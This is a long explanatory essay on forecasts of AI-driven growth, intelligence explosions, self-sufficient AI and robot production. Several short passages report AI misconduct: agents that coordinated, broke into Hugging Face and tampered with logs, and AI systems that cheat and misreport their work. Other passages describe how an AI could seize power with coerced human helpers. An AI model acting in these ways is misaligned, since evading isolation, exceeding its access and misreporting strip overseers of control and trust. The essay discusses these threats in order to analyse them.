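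Clancy replied that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow things down. An AI might have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because nobody has recorded the data it needs. Crops need time to grow, and medical researchers have to wait for diseases to progress. Many professions require licences, and people may still want human performers and judges. Some AI work would also cancel out, as when rival companies use AI to advertise against each other.

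He didn't think any one of these would be enough to prevent explosive growth. But the products of industries without bottlenecks would become cheap, so those industries would make up less of GDP and the slow ones would dominate the economy.

Besiroglu doubted that the delays would last. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, watching it explode and spending the next year redesigning it. AI could also plan better experiments and replace some with simulations. He wanted anyone who predicted that a raw material would limit growth to show that the material was vital and irreplaceable, and that nobody could increase its supply even tenfold. He took regulation more seriously, but thought the possible profits would create enormous pressure to change or avoid the rules.

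Clancy found many of these answers speculative. Besiroglu conceded great uncertainty and called anything between 25 and 75 percent a reasonable probability. Clancy proposed that they talk again when GDP per person had tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2 percent growth and six years at 20 percent.

### Late AGI and slow AGI

Some of Clancy's bottlenecks are reasons to think that AI won't be able to do certain jobs for a long time. Others would slow the economy even if AI could do every job. People often combine these into one argument for gradual change, but people would be in a very different position if AGI arrived late than if it arrived and then changed the economy slowly.

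Cunningham uses the demanding definition of AGI, which includes physical work, so AGI hasn't arrived if production still has to wait for human workers. He argues that Jones and Tonetti's growth forecasts are modest because they assume AGI is decades away, and he asks why they are so confident about that. Their own model supports his reading, since in it growth explodes once machines can do everything.

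Cunningham imagines starting with 100 million AGIs, each equivalent to one worker, and doubling their number every year. If they were all in the United States, its effective workforce would roughly double each year. As in Sytsma's Agent World, each doubling would raise output by nearly 60 percent, even without more buildings or machinery. Cunningham's draft gives the increase as one third, but the corrected figure strengthens his case.

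Some forecasters think that AGI, or something close to it, would change the economy slowly. Cunningham cites a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine AI surpassing people in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The experts expected this to add only 1.5 percent to GDP growth over 2025–2050, compared with slow AI progress. AI that is better at most tasks may still leave bottlenecks, but there would be twenty years after 2030 to remove them. To defend this forecast, the experts would need to explain what else would hold the economy back.

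Regulation, shortages of materials and the time that experiments take could all keep the human economy in place, but most of these obstacles wouldn't make people necessary as workers. If an automated mine has to wait three years for a permit, its owner still has no use for miners. People would keep their jobs only if the law reserved the work for them or customers wanted a human to do it. Cunningham accepts that customers might pay extra for human teachers and therapists, but points out that the output of everything else could still double every year. The argument that production will continue to need human labour therefore depends mostly on AGI arriving late.

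Kokotajlo warns that disaster could come before growth speeds up, which would apply even if AGI arrived late. Jones adds that weak links could make the risks arrive sooner, because damage to one link can stop a whole chain. For example, someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

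## How long the period between AGI and superintelligence would last

If AGI arrives, an economy built around it would keep that form only until superintelligence appeared, so the length of the gap determines how much AGI could change first. In Tom Cunningham's example of slow adoption, output is less than 2 percent higher one year after AGI and 49 times as large after ten years. In that example, AGI would barely have affected the economy if superintelligence followed within a year, but would have produced the largest boom in history if superintelligence took ten.

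The length of this period depends on how AGI is defined. The demanding definition includes physical work, but people do AI research almost entirely on computers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI may well take over AI research before most other work. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They point out that AI research has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies know their own work better than they know other people's. So AI might far surpass people at every kind of desk work while robots still couldn't rewire a house. Under the demanding definition, there would then be no period of ordinary AGI. Researchers therefore usually measure the period from when AI can do all intellectual work, or just all AI research.

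### How AI could speed up its own development

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chan and colleagues use the term for AI-driven progress that achieves years of advances in months or less. This progress could come from better chips or better software. New chips usually require years of factory building, but a company can use better software to develop the next improvement almost immediately, so the fastest scenarios rely on software.

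The research workforce would first grow enormously. OpenAI has enough computing power to produce about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and in one set of tests AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues calculate that at that rate OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading AI companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power as today's systems and that OpenAI would reserve none for customers.

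A larger workforce makes research faster, but progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement takes less time than the last. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI researchers on a fixed number of chips, and they find a way to run the same AI on half the computing power. The chips can now run 2,000 researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency requires twice as much work, it will take as long as the last one, and progress will be steady. If it requires only 1.6 times as much work, it will take 80 percent as long. If it requires 2.4 times as much, it will take 20 percent longer, and progress will slow.

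Trammell and Korinek's measure of returns to research, r, is here the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is above one.

The usual equation for software quality, A, is

dA/dt = E<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>,

where E is research effort. A high λ means that extra researchers add a lot, and a high β means that new ideas quickly get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. That rate increases as software improves if λ is larger than β. Since r is λ/β, this is the same as saying that r is above one.

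For example, suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The first five doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and 4.9 months, or about 40 months instead of the 60 they would take without acceleration. Ten doublings take 54 months. The total approaches 60 months as more doublings are added but never exceeds it, so the formula implies that software would become infinitely good after five years.

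Chan and colleagues use less conservative numbers. Their first doubling takes four and a half months, and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. By the same arithmetic, the infinitely many doublings that remain would all fit into less than two more months, so something would have to slow the process by then, and it might do so much earlier.

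### What could slow the feedback

The estimates of r are uncertain. Chan and colleagues take theirs from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three areas, the plausible range extends below one, where progress would fade. The average λ is 1.4, which means that twice as many researchers would make more than twice as much progress. Modelers usually assume they would make less than twice as much, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is one and r stays the same, the 17 months become about 23.

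A slightly lower r would make a much bigger difference. If r were 1.1 and β were 1, progress would take about five years to become ten times as fast. Software would have to become ten billion times better along the way, and it may not have that much room to improve.

Historical data may also exaggerate r, because AI companies were rapidly adding chips while their software improved. Some ideas help mainly at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains with plenty of computing power than with little. Such ideas would help less if the stock of chips were fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, so the true figure could also be higher.

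Researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running AI. If ideas have to be tested at close to the scale of the largest models, experiments will need more chips as the models grow. Ten times as many AI researchers with the same number of chips might just wait longer to run their experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must, but researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this.

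Good data could also run short. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI can practise mathematics, programming and much of AI research by attempting problems and checking its answers, but in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow. AI could then become superhuman at programming years before it became superhuman at medicine, which would lengthen the period before superintelligence in nearly every field.

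Another limit is that some research has to happen in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this could postpone an explosion. If a project consists of 100 day-long experiments, each designed from the result of the last, it takes 100 days whether the laboratory has ten researchers or ten million. AI can think faster between experiments, but that doesn't shorten the experiments.

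Some research tasks may also still need people, which would limit the pace of research just as such tasks limit output. But if those tasks made up a twentieth of the work, research could still advance by up to two decades in a year.

### Why the length of each cycle matters

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks economists have paid too little attention to how long it takes to get from one AI system to an improved successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvements come in steps, and a training run for a leading model can take three months or more.

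Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If every doubling took at least a month, only finitely many would fit into any finite period, so computer speed would stay finite.

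He doubts that generation times could fall close to zero. Rewriting the software tools around a model takes seconds, but that is a small part of what makes AI better and would soon stop helping. In a more plausible explosion, growth speeds up as machines replace people in the loop, then settles at a fast but steady rate because the cycles can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off at some ceiling. That ceiling might be well below the limits of intelligence, for example because the AI lacks training data or its basic design can't go further.

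This is a good argument against infinite progress but a weaker one for a long period between AGI and superintelligence, because superintelligence doesn't require infinite progress. The table shows how long different amounts of progress would take if the first doubling takes 12 months. In the last column, each doubling needs its own training run of at least three months.

| Doublings needed | All take 12 months | Each takes 20% less time | 20% less time, but at least 3 months |
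|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 years | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 4.5 years | 4.7 years |
| 20 | 20 years | 4.9 years | 7.2 years |
| 40 | 40 years | 5.0 years | 12.2 years |

If acceleration is unlimited, the distance from AGI to superintelligence hardly affects how long the period lasts, because the doublings after the first few take little time in total. If progress is steady, that distance matters more than any other factor. The three-month minimum per doubling changes almost nothing if ten doublings are enough, but adds seven years if superintelligence takes 40. However, a single training run might bring several doublings at once, which would weaken the limit.

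Nobody knows how doublings of software quality translate into intelligence, so nobody can use a chart of them to tell how long the period would last. A twofold gain in efficiency lets a company run twice as many copies of the same AI, but a million mediocre physicists may not be able to do what one Einstein could. Definitions of superintelligence also vary, and the one Genewein and colleagues use could be much further from AGI than one that only requires beating the best individual in each field.

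### Davidson's forecasts

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, the researcher Tom Davidson tried to estimate both how far AI would have to improve and how fast it would do so. He mainly studied the time from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the world's intellectual work to AI that could do all of it. He measured progress in "effective compute", which rises when companies spend more on chips, when chips get better and when software uses them more efficiently.

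Davidson's best guess was that the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. In his most detailed model, a 10,000-fold increase takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help with the research and about five if it does. When he ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years, and one run in ten took less than ten months. His own best guess was also three years, with a 10 percent chance of more than 20 years.

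He expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year. AGI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year. If ten times the effort means ten times the speed, a year would bring ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement. But if the AI researchers often duplicate each other's work, so that ten times the effort brings only four times the speed, a year would bring four doublings. That is a sixteenfold improvement, which might not be enough to reach superintelligence within the year.

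Davidson said this step wasn't his main focus, and his model leaves out data and the delay between building an AI and using it. If he is roughly right, though, most of the economic transformation people associate with AGI would have to happen in the few years before AGI arrives. AI able to do a fifth of intellectual work could already add around $10 trillion a year to world output if companies used it wherever it was profitable.

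Superintelligence might not show up in economic output straight away. In the growth model in Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited intellectual labour makes the economy only about four times as large until technology improves or people build more machines and buildings. So even if AI's abilities rose quickly, its economic effects could rise more slowly. The effects could also rise faster than the abilities if each new system were easier to adopt than the last.

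In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson and Daniel Eth looked at software alone and found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which suggests r is above one. If so, the first AI able to do all AI research might lead to dramatically better AI within months, even with no new chips.

The more recent *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the rest of the economy. It models several kinds of research that speed one another up. Better software speeds up chip design, for instance, and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind. In a simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors.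 Tasks that are hard to automate don't change this result if automation advances quickly enough. An explosion is easier to reach in this model because the software loop doesn't have to be strong enough to cause it alone, but the process is slower because it partly relies on chips and investment.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) rely less on this feedback. They point out that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI's total intellectual labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Each year, the computing power used to train leading models has risen about 4.5-fold, and better training methods have roughly tripled what each unit of it can achieve. Other improvements, such as teaching models to use tools, may add another factor of three.

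Suppose AI did 1 percent of the world's research and its contribution grew tenfold a year, which is slower than these trends. Its contribution would match that of all human researchers after two years and be a hundred times as large after four. Human research effort growing at 5 percent a year would take about 94 years to grow a hundredfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, with the Second World War lasting about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours.

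Their forecast is about technology in general and doesn't give a date for superintelligence. But it suggests that the period could be short even if r is below one, as long as companies keep adding chips at the present rate.

These forecasts are less independent than they look. Davidson co-wrote most of them, including the paper by Chan and colleagues, and several rely on the same few estimates of how software has improved.

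### What AI contributes to AI research so far

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. As Chan and colleagues report, Anthropic says AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says AI completed 26 percent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

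The increase is remarkable, but neither figure measures how much faster research is going. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The share can also rise because AI does tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. And faster coding may not have sped up a project much if the researchers mostly waited for chips or debated what to try next. Anthropic also has an interest in the impression these figures make.

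Other evidence is mixed. An automated system produced a machine-learning paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at a main conference. AI systems have sometimes beaten people at predicting which research ideas would work. But they cheat on tasks, misreport what they have done and get stuck. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

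Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to calculate whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating if companies hired no more people and bought no more chips. This could happen before AI research is fully automated. Full automation wouldn't guarantee it, though, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the AI improved.

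The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI by combining results from many tests. By one estimate, the acceleration of AI progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since companies began using AI agents to write code, the gain seems to have been about 9 percent per point. These gains compound, so ten points would make research about four times as productive at 15 percent per point, but only 2.4 times at 9 percent.

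So AI is speeding up AI research, but not enough for the acceleration to continue without more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues also see signs that the gain per point is rising, and their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9 percent figure comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may be wrong. Two of the co-authors, writing for METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Chan and colleagues say that AI hasn't reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

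Even self-sustaining acceleration might not lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI might become extraordinarily good at the narrow ones, because the results are easy to check, but improve much more slowly at broad tasks such as running a hospital. An intelligence explosion inside AI companies could then leave most jobs unaffected for years.

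### Slowing down on purpose

People could also choose to lengthen the period because the systems that do AI research are becoming harder to oversee. Chan and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. If similar systems were designing their own successors, a mistake or a deliberate change could pass from one generation to the next.

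Ord mentions pauses when AI reaches certain levels of ability, and limits on how much it may improve each month. These would have different effects. In the example where each doubling takes 20 percent less time, a six-month pause delays everything after it by six months, whether superintelligence is ten doublings away or 20. A rule that no doubling may take less than six months doesn't affect the first four, but it lengthens the time for ten doublings from four and a half years to six, and for 20 doublings from under five years to almost 11.

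A pause in training might delay progress by less than its own length. If companies keep installing chips during the pause, they will have more chips when they resume training. They could also use the time to plan experiments. If the pause led to better safety methods, governments that would otherwise have banned later progress might find it more acceptable.

A speed limit would be hard to enforce. Ord notes that there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. Companies would dispute whether a new system was twice as good. They also use their best systems internally before selling them, so a regulator might not know that the limit applied. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much of their research AI does, and that independent inspectors work inside some companies. They also want governments to develop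 ways to pause particular research at data centres.

Competition also makes stopping difficult, because a company that is three months ahead and stops for six months will probably end up behind. A country might fear the same. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments, before signing any agreement, to prepare tools for checking that others comply. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing down every company except one it favoured.

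If research on better AI stopped, people could still use the AI they already had. The chips that had been running experiments could serve customers, and businesses would have longer to reorganise. In Cunningham's example, superintelligence is due three years after AGI, and a two-year delay would give AGI enough time to nearly double the economy first.

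## How soon machines could sustain and expand production without people

An AI that surpassed every human scientist could still depend on people to make its chips, cool and repair the buildings that house it, and operate the power plants that supply its electricity. If better software alone produced superintelligence within months, the mines, factories and power lines would have changed little. So superintelligence could arrive years before machines could manage without people.

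### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

At the start of 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She defines it as AI that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

At first, the AI could run more copies of itself on the same chips by compressing its software. After that it would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build buildings and power plants for the chips. They would also have to replace everything that wore out. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

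Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run power plants through robots, but if people still ran all the plants and few robots existed, it could lose electricity before it had built enough robots to run them. Cotra expects this obstacle to delay self-sufficiency by no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would hurry to automate their own work.

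She chose this milestone because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. But an AI could seize power earlier if it could persuade or force people to keep working for it. So she also wants to track how many people a given population of AIs still needs, and whether those people must be specialists or could follow instructions through an earpiece. She guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. If that fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough to sustain the AI.

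In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra defines three further thresholds by what would happen if people stopped working in an industry. The table illustrates them with invented numbers for an industry that makes 100 units when people and AI work together.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 80 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 50 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 1 |

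At the adequacy stage, machines can produce something without people, however badly. At parity, losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner no longer helps a computer win.

Self-sufficiency requires slightly more than adequacy throughout the industries that supply AI, since machines must replace equipment faster than it fails. Supremacy in those industries would come well after self-sufficiency, and in between, AI could survive without people but would produce less than with their help. Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting systems could learn physical jobs from much less data, so automating production would then mainly require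 building and deploying enough robots.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

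Lee doubts that today's robots have good enough bodies. Robots can dance, but picking up something fragile is harder because it requires exactly the right amount of force. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can move very precisely. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data needed to train robots properly. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their brains than their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were.

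If a person can do a job by controlling a machine from a distance, the machine's body is good enough for that job. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, and have also performed surgery and built structures under the sea. Amputees have farmed and welded with a hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These examples support Cotra's view of hands. But a surgical robot works in a hospital with technicians to look after it, so its precision doesn't show that a robot could work for years in a mine.

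Lee is at least as worried about durability and repair. Six years before the debate, he tried a sidewalk delivery robot and wrote that such robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, though he knows of no major breakthrough they needed. He suspects repairs, engineering work and low profits held them back. A humanoid prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

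Robots can maintain their numbers only if each one, on average, does at least as much work in its life as it takes to build another. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours of robot work to make one robot, including its parts and materials. A robot that works 20 hours a day and lasts five weeks does only 700 hours of work, so the number of robots would shrink even if they did nothing except build robots. A robot that lasts a year does 7,300 hours, enough to make seven others. Repairs that take little work would have much the same effect as a longer life.

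Even with excellent robots, some jobs might still need a person. Lee expects companies to use specialised machines for 95 to 99 percent of the work and hire someone to carry parts to the machine or fix it when it breaks. These jobs would be scattered around the world, in Chilean mines, in forests, in crawl spaces and up telephone poles. Suppose the industries that supply AI have 100,000 sites, and each needs one hour of human help a day at an unpredictable time. That is only 12,500 full-time jobs' worth of work. But if each site needs somebody on call day and night, covering the shifts takes four or five people per site, or nearly half a million in total.

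Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could get by with only thousands of people. Lee thinks AI would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions. But he agrees that, if people were willing, an AI could run a whole society by directing them through wearable cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but their machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things like which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn it by reading and experimenting. The AI would have to do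 so before its existing chips wore out.

Lee wasn't sure automating chip factories would be so profitable, since he assumes machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra pointed out that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced ones, can supply. That shortage is a strong reason to automate the work that limits chip production, but a small supplier of valves or chemicals has less reason to automate, since its customers may be happy with its human staff. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take on such work too, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

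AI might also become self-sufficient without many robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could direct people and machines in laboratories to create tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some technology of this kind, but thinks it could take decades. He notes that aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that can land on a branch and fly as efficiently as a bird. Nobody knows how to make steel and plastic heal the way a cut finger does. Cotra and Lee disagree about how fast a superintelligence could invent something radically new, and neither offers evidence that would settle it.

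Cotra and Lee agree more about what to watch over the next few years. Cotra wants to track the quality of robotic hands and the number of humanoid robots, and would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even with poor hands, because companies could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. He would also look closely at repair costs.

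Cotra and Lee would interpret progress in specialised machines differently. Cotra would count any automation of mines, power plants or chip factories as evidence for her forecast. Lee would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people were still doing the last 1 percent of the work. Both could be right about different things, since specialised machines might reduce the number of people AI needs from tens of millions to a few hundred thousand without ever reducing it to zero.

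### How many robots there are and what they cost

By the test Cotra and Lee both use, production of humanoid robots is growing fast from almost nothing. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates the output of five kinds of robot.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
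| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because doubling is easy when numbers are tiny, and because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Few humanoids can do much useful work. Four-legged robots are a better guide because they already have paying customers in inspection and security.

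Humanoid robots now cost far less than Lee's million-dollar prototype. Binder writes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Making more of them could lower prices further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that solar panels became about 20 percent cheaper each time the total number installed doubled. If humanoids followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold rise in the total number made would cut their price by about 97.5 percent.

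A robot's value to a buyer depends on how long it keeps working as well as on its price. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. But if it broke down every week, it would earn only about $5,000 between repairs, and an expensive repair could cost that much. Lee's account of batteries and breakdowns is an illustration, and neither he nor Cotra gives a measured failure rate for humanoids. Reliability is one of the main reasons they disagree, so published repair records from working robots would be more useful than more sales forecasts.

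Denain and Rivière also ask how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Reducers, the gears that let a small fast motor move a heavy limb, would run short first. Manufacturers make about 3 million of one type a year, and each humanoid in their calculation needs six, so current output is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 at best, and two years or more in most Western countries.

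If the breakthrough came at the end of 2027, a date used only for illustration, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. If production then doubled every year and no robots wore out, the total would reach 100 million between 2033 and 2036. That would be six to nine years after the breakthrough, somewhat faster than the 10 to 20 years Lee expects it to take to go from a good prototype to at least 100 million robots.

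These estimates assume that ordinary people run the factories and that robots don't help to build robots. Much faster growth would require robots to help build more robots.

### How fast machines could build more machines

An industrial explosion could begin before AI became self-sufficient. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, and displaced workers moved into those jobs, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people.

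Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides the industrial explosion into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. It might guide a novice through repairing a pump, so a factory could get expert work from almost anyone. Output could rise considerably, but the number of workers would still limit it. In the second phase, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. The third would use atomically precise manufacturing, assembling things atom by atom, as Yudkowsky's nanosystems would.

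The second phase removes the limit on workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that growth should then accelerate, as a larger population of AIs finds better methods. This feedback loop includes chip production, so it could continue until natural resources ran short, whereas a loop in software alone would eventually need more chips.

Estimates of the doubling time vary enormously. Some of the shortest come from the independent researcher Carl Shulman, who explained them in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*.

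| Source | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | about 2.5 years | an example in which factories can copy themselves in two years and three quarters of them do so |
| Binder | about a year, or under two with construction delays | what US industries buy from one another |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | under 6 months | how soon a $100,000 robot earns back its price |
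| 80,000 Hours | well under a year, eventually perhaps a month for solar energy | costs of chips, robots and solar panels, and how fast living things multiply |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | days or weeks at the peak | fruit flies, which can double their total weight in less than a week |

Binder's estimate uses the most detailed data. The US government publishes tables showing what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, such as the electricity, ore and machining that went into aluminium. Other tables list the equipment each industry owns. Binder models an economy in which robots and computer chips replace the workers, then calculates its maximum growth rate using a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann.

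The result is surprising because output now takes decades to double with much the same machines. Binder explains that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because extra factories, like the baker's extra ovens, would stand idle. An automated economy could reinvest far more. If owners reinvested half of output and people consumed the other half, both output and consumption would still double every 20 months.

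Getting started would take longer, because today's economy has few robots and not enough machine tools to make them quickly. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two years to double again. Prices of physical goods rise at first because investors compete for machinery and building crews. Factories might hire more people for a while. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so the first few doublings would have plenty of uses.

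Binder finds that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly slow growth, since they are a small part of total output. This partly answers Lee's concern about durability, because a robot that lasts a tenth as long costs roughly ten times as much per hour of work. The calculation shows that an automated economy could get enough machines and materials to double every year or two. But it assumes that robots can do the work, so it doesn't address a shortage of capable robots or show when the doubling would start.

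The shorter estimates are weaker. Shulman points out that an advanced AI chip costs about $30,000, which is 300 hours' pay for a skilled professional earning $100 an hour. If the chip could do the same work, running around the clock, it would earn enough to buy another chip in less than two weeks. But building another chip could take longer than that, just as a restaurant that could earn back its cost in a month might still take a year to build. The price of AI's work would also fall as more chips did it. Shulman notes that TSMC owned about $100 billion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and had sales of around $70 billion, so rapid expansion would make chips much more expensive.

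Energy may be a better benchmark. Solar panels can generate as much energy as was used to make them in under a year, and some thin panels in sunny deserts can do so in about eight months. These figures spread the energy used to build the panel factory over many years of production, so they understate the energy needed to double output quickly. Shulman expects improved technology to overcome this and eventually bring the doubling time for energy down to about a month.

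Shulman also noted that cyanobacteria can double in as little as 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, so physics allows very fast copying. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that larger and more complex organisms usually multiply more slowly. Shulman answered that this is partly because animals have to search for food and learn, whereas engineers can supply machines with energy and copy a trained AI instantly. Farmers have bred chickens that grow to an enormous size in six weeks when they have unlimited food. But a robot economy has to begin with ore, whereas a fruit fly eats fruit that a tree has already made. These examples make doubling in days conceivable, but they don't show that anyone could soon build an industry that doubles that fast.

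Laws and planning rules might slow this, but Shulman and Binder, like Christiano, doubt that every country would hold back. The military advantage alone would be large, since a country two years ahead in an economy that doubles every year would produce four times as much as its rivals.

### How long the growth could last on Earth

Even if nobody stopped an industrial explosion, the Earth's supply of energy would. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts human energy production at about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Dividing the sunlight by current use gives 10,000, and the base-2 logarithm of 10,000 is the number of doublings that would bring energy use up to the total:

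log<sub>2</sub>(10,000) ≈ 13.3

The table shows how long this would take at three rates of growth, and how much sooner energy use would reach a smaller share of sunlight.

| Energy use as a share of sunlight | Doublings from today | At 3% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 156 years | 7 years | 7 months |
| 10% | 10 | 234 years | 10 years | 10 months |
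| 100% | 13.3 | 312 years | 13 years | 13 months |

Using all the sunlight would require covering the whole Earth, leaving none for crops or forests. Shulman considers 5 or 10 percent more realistic, which removes only three or four doublings.

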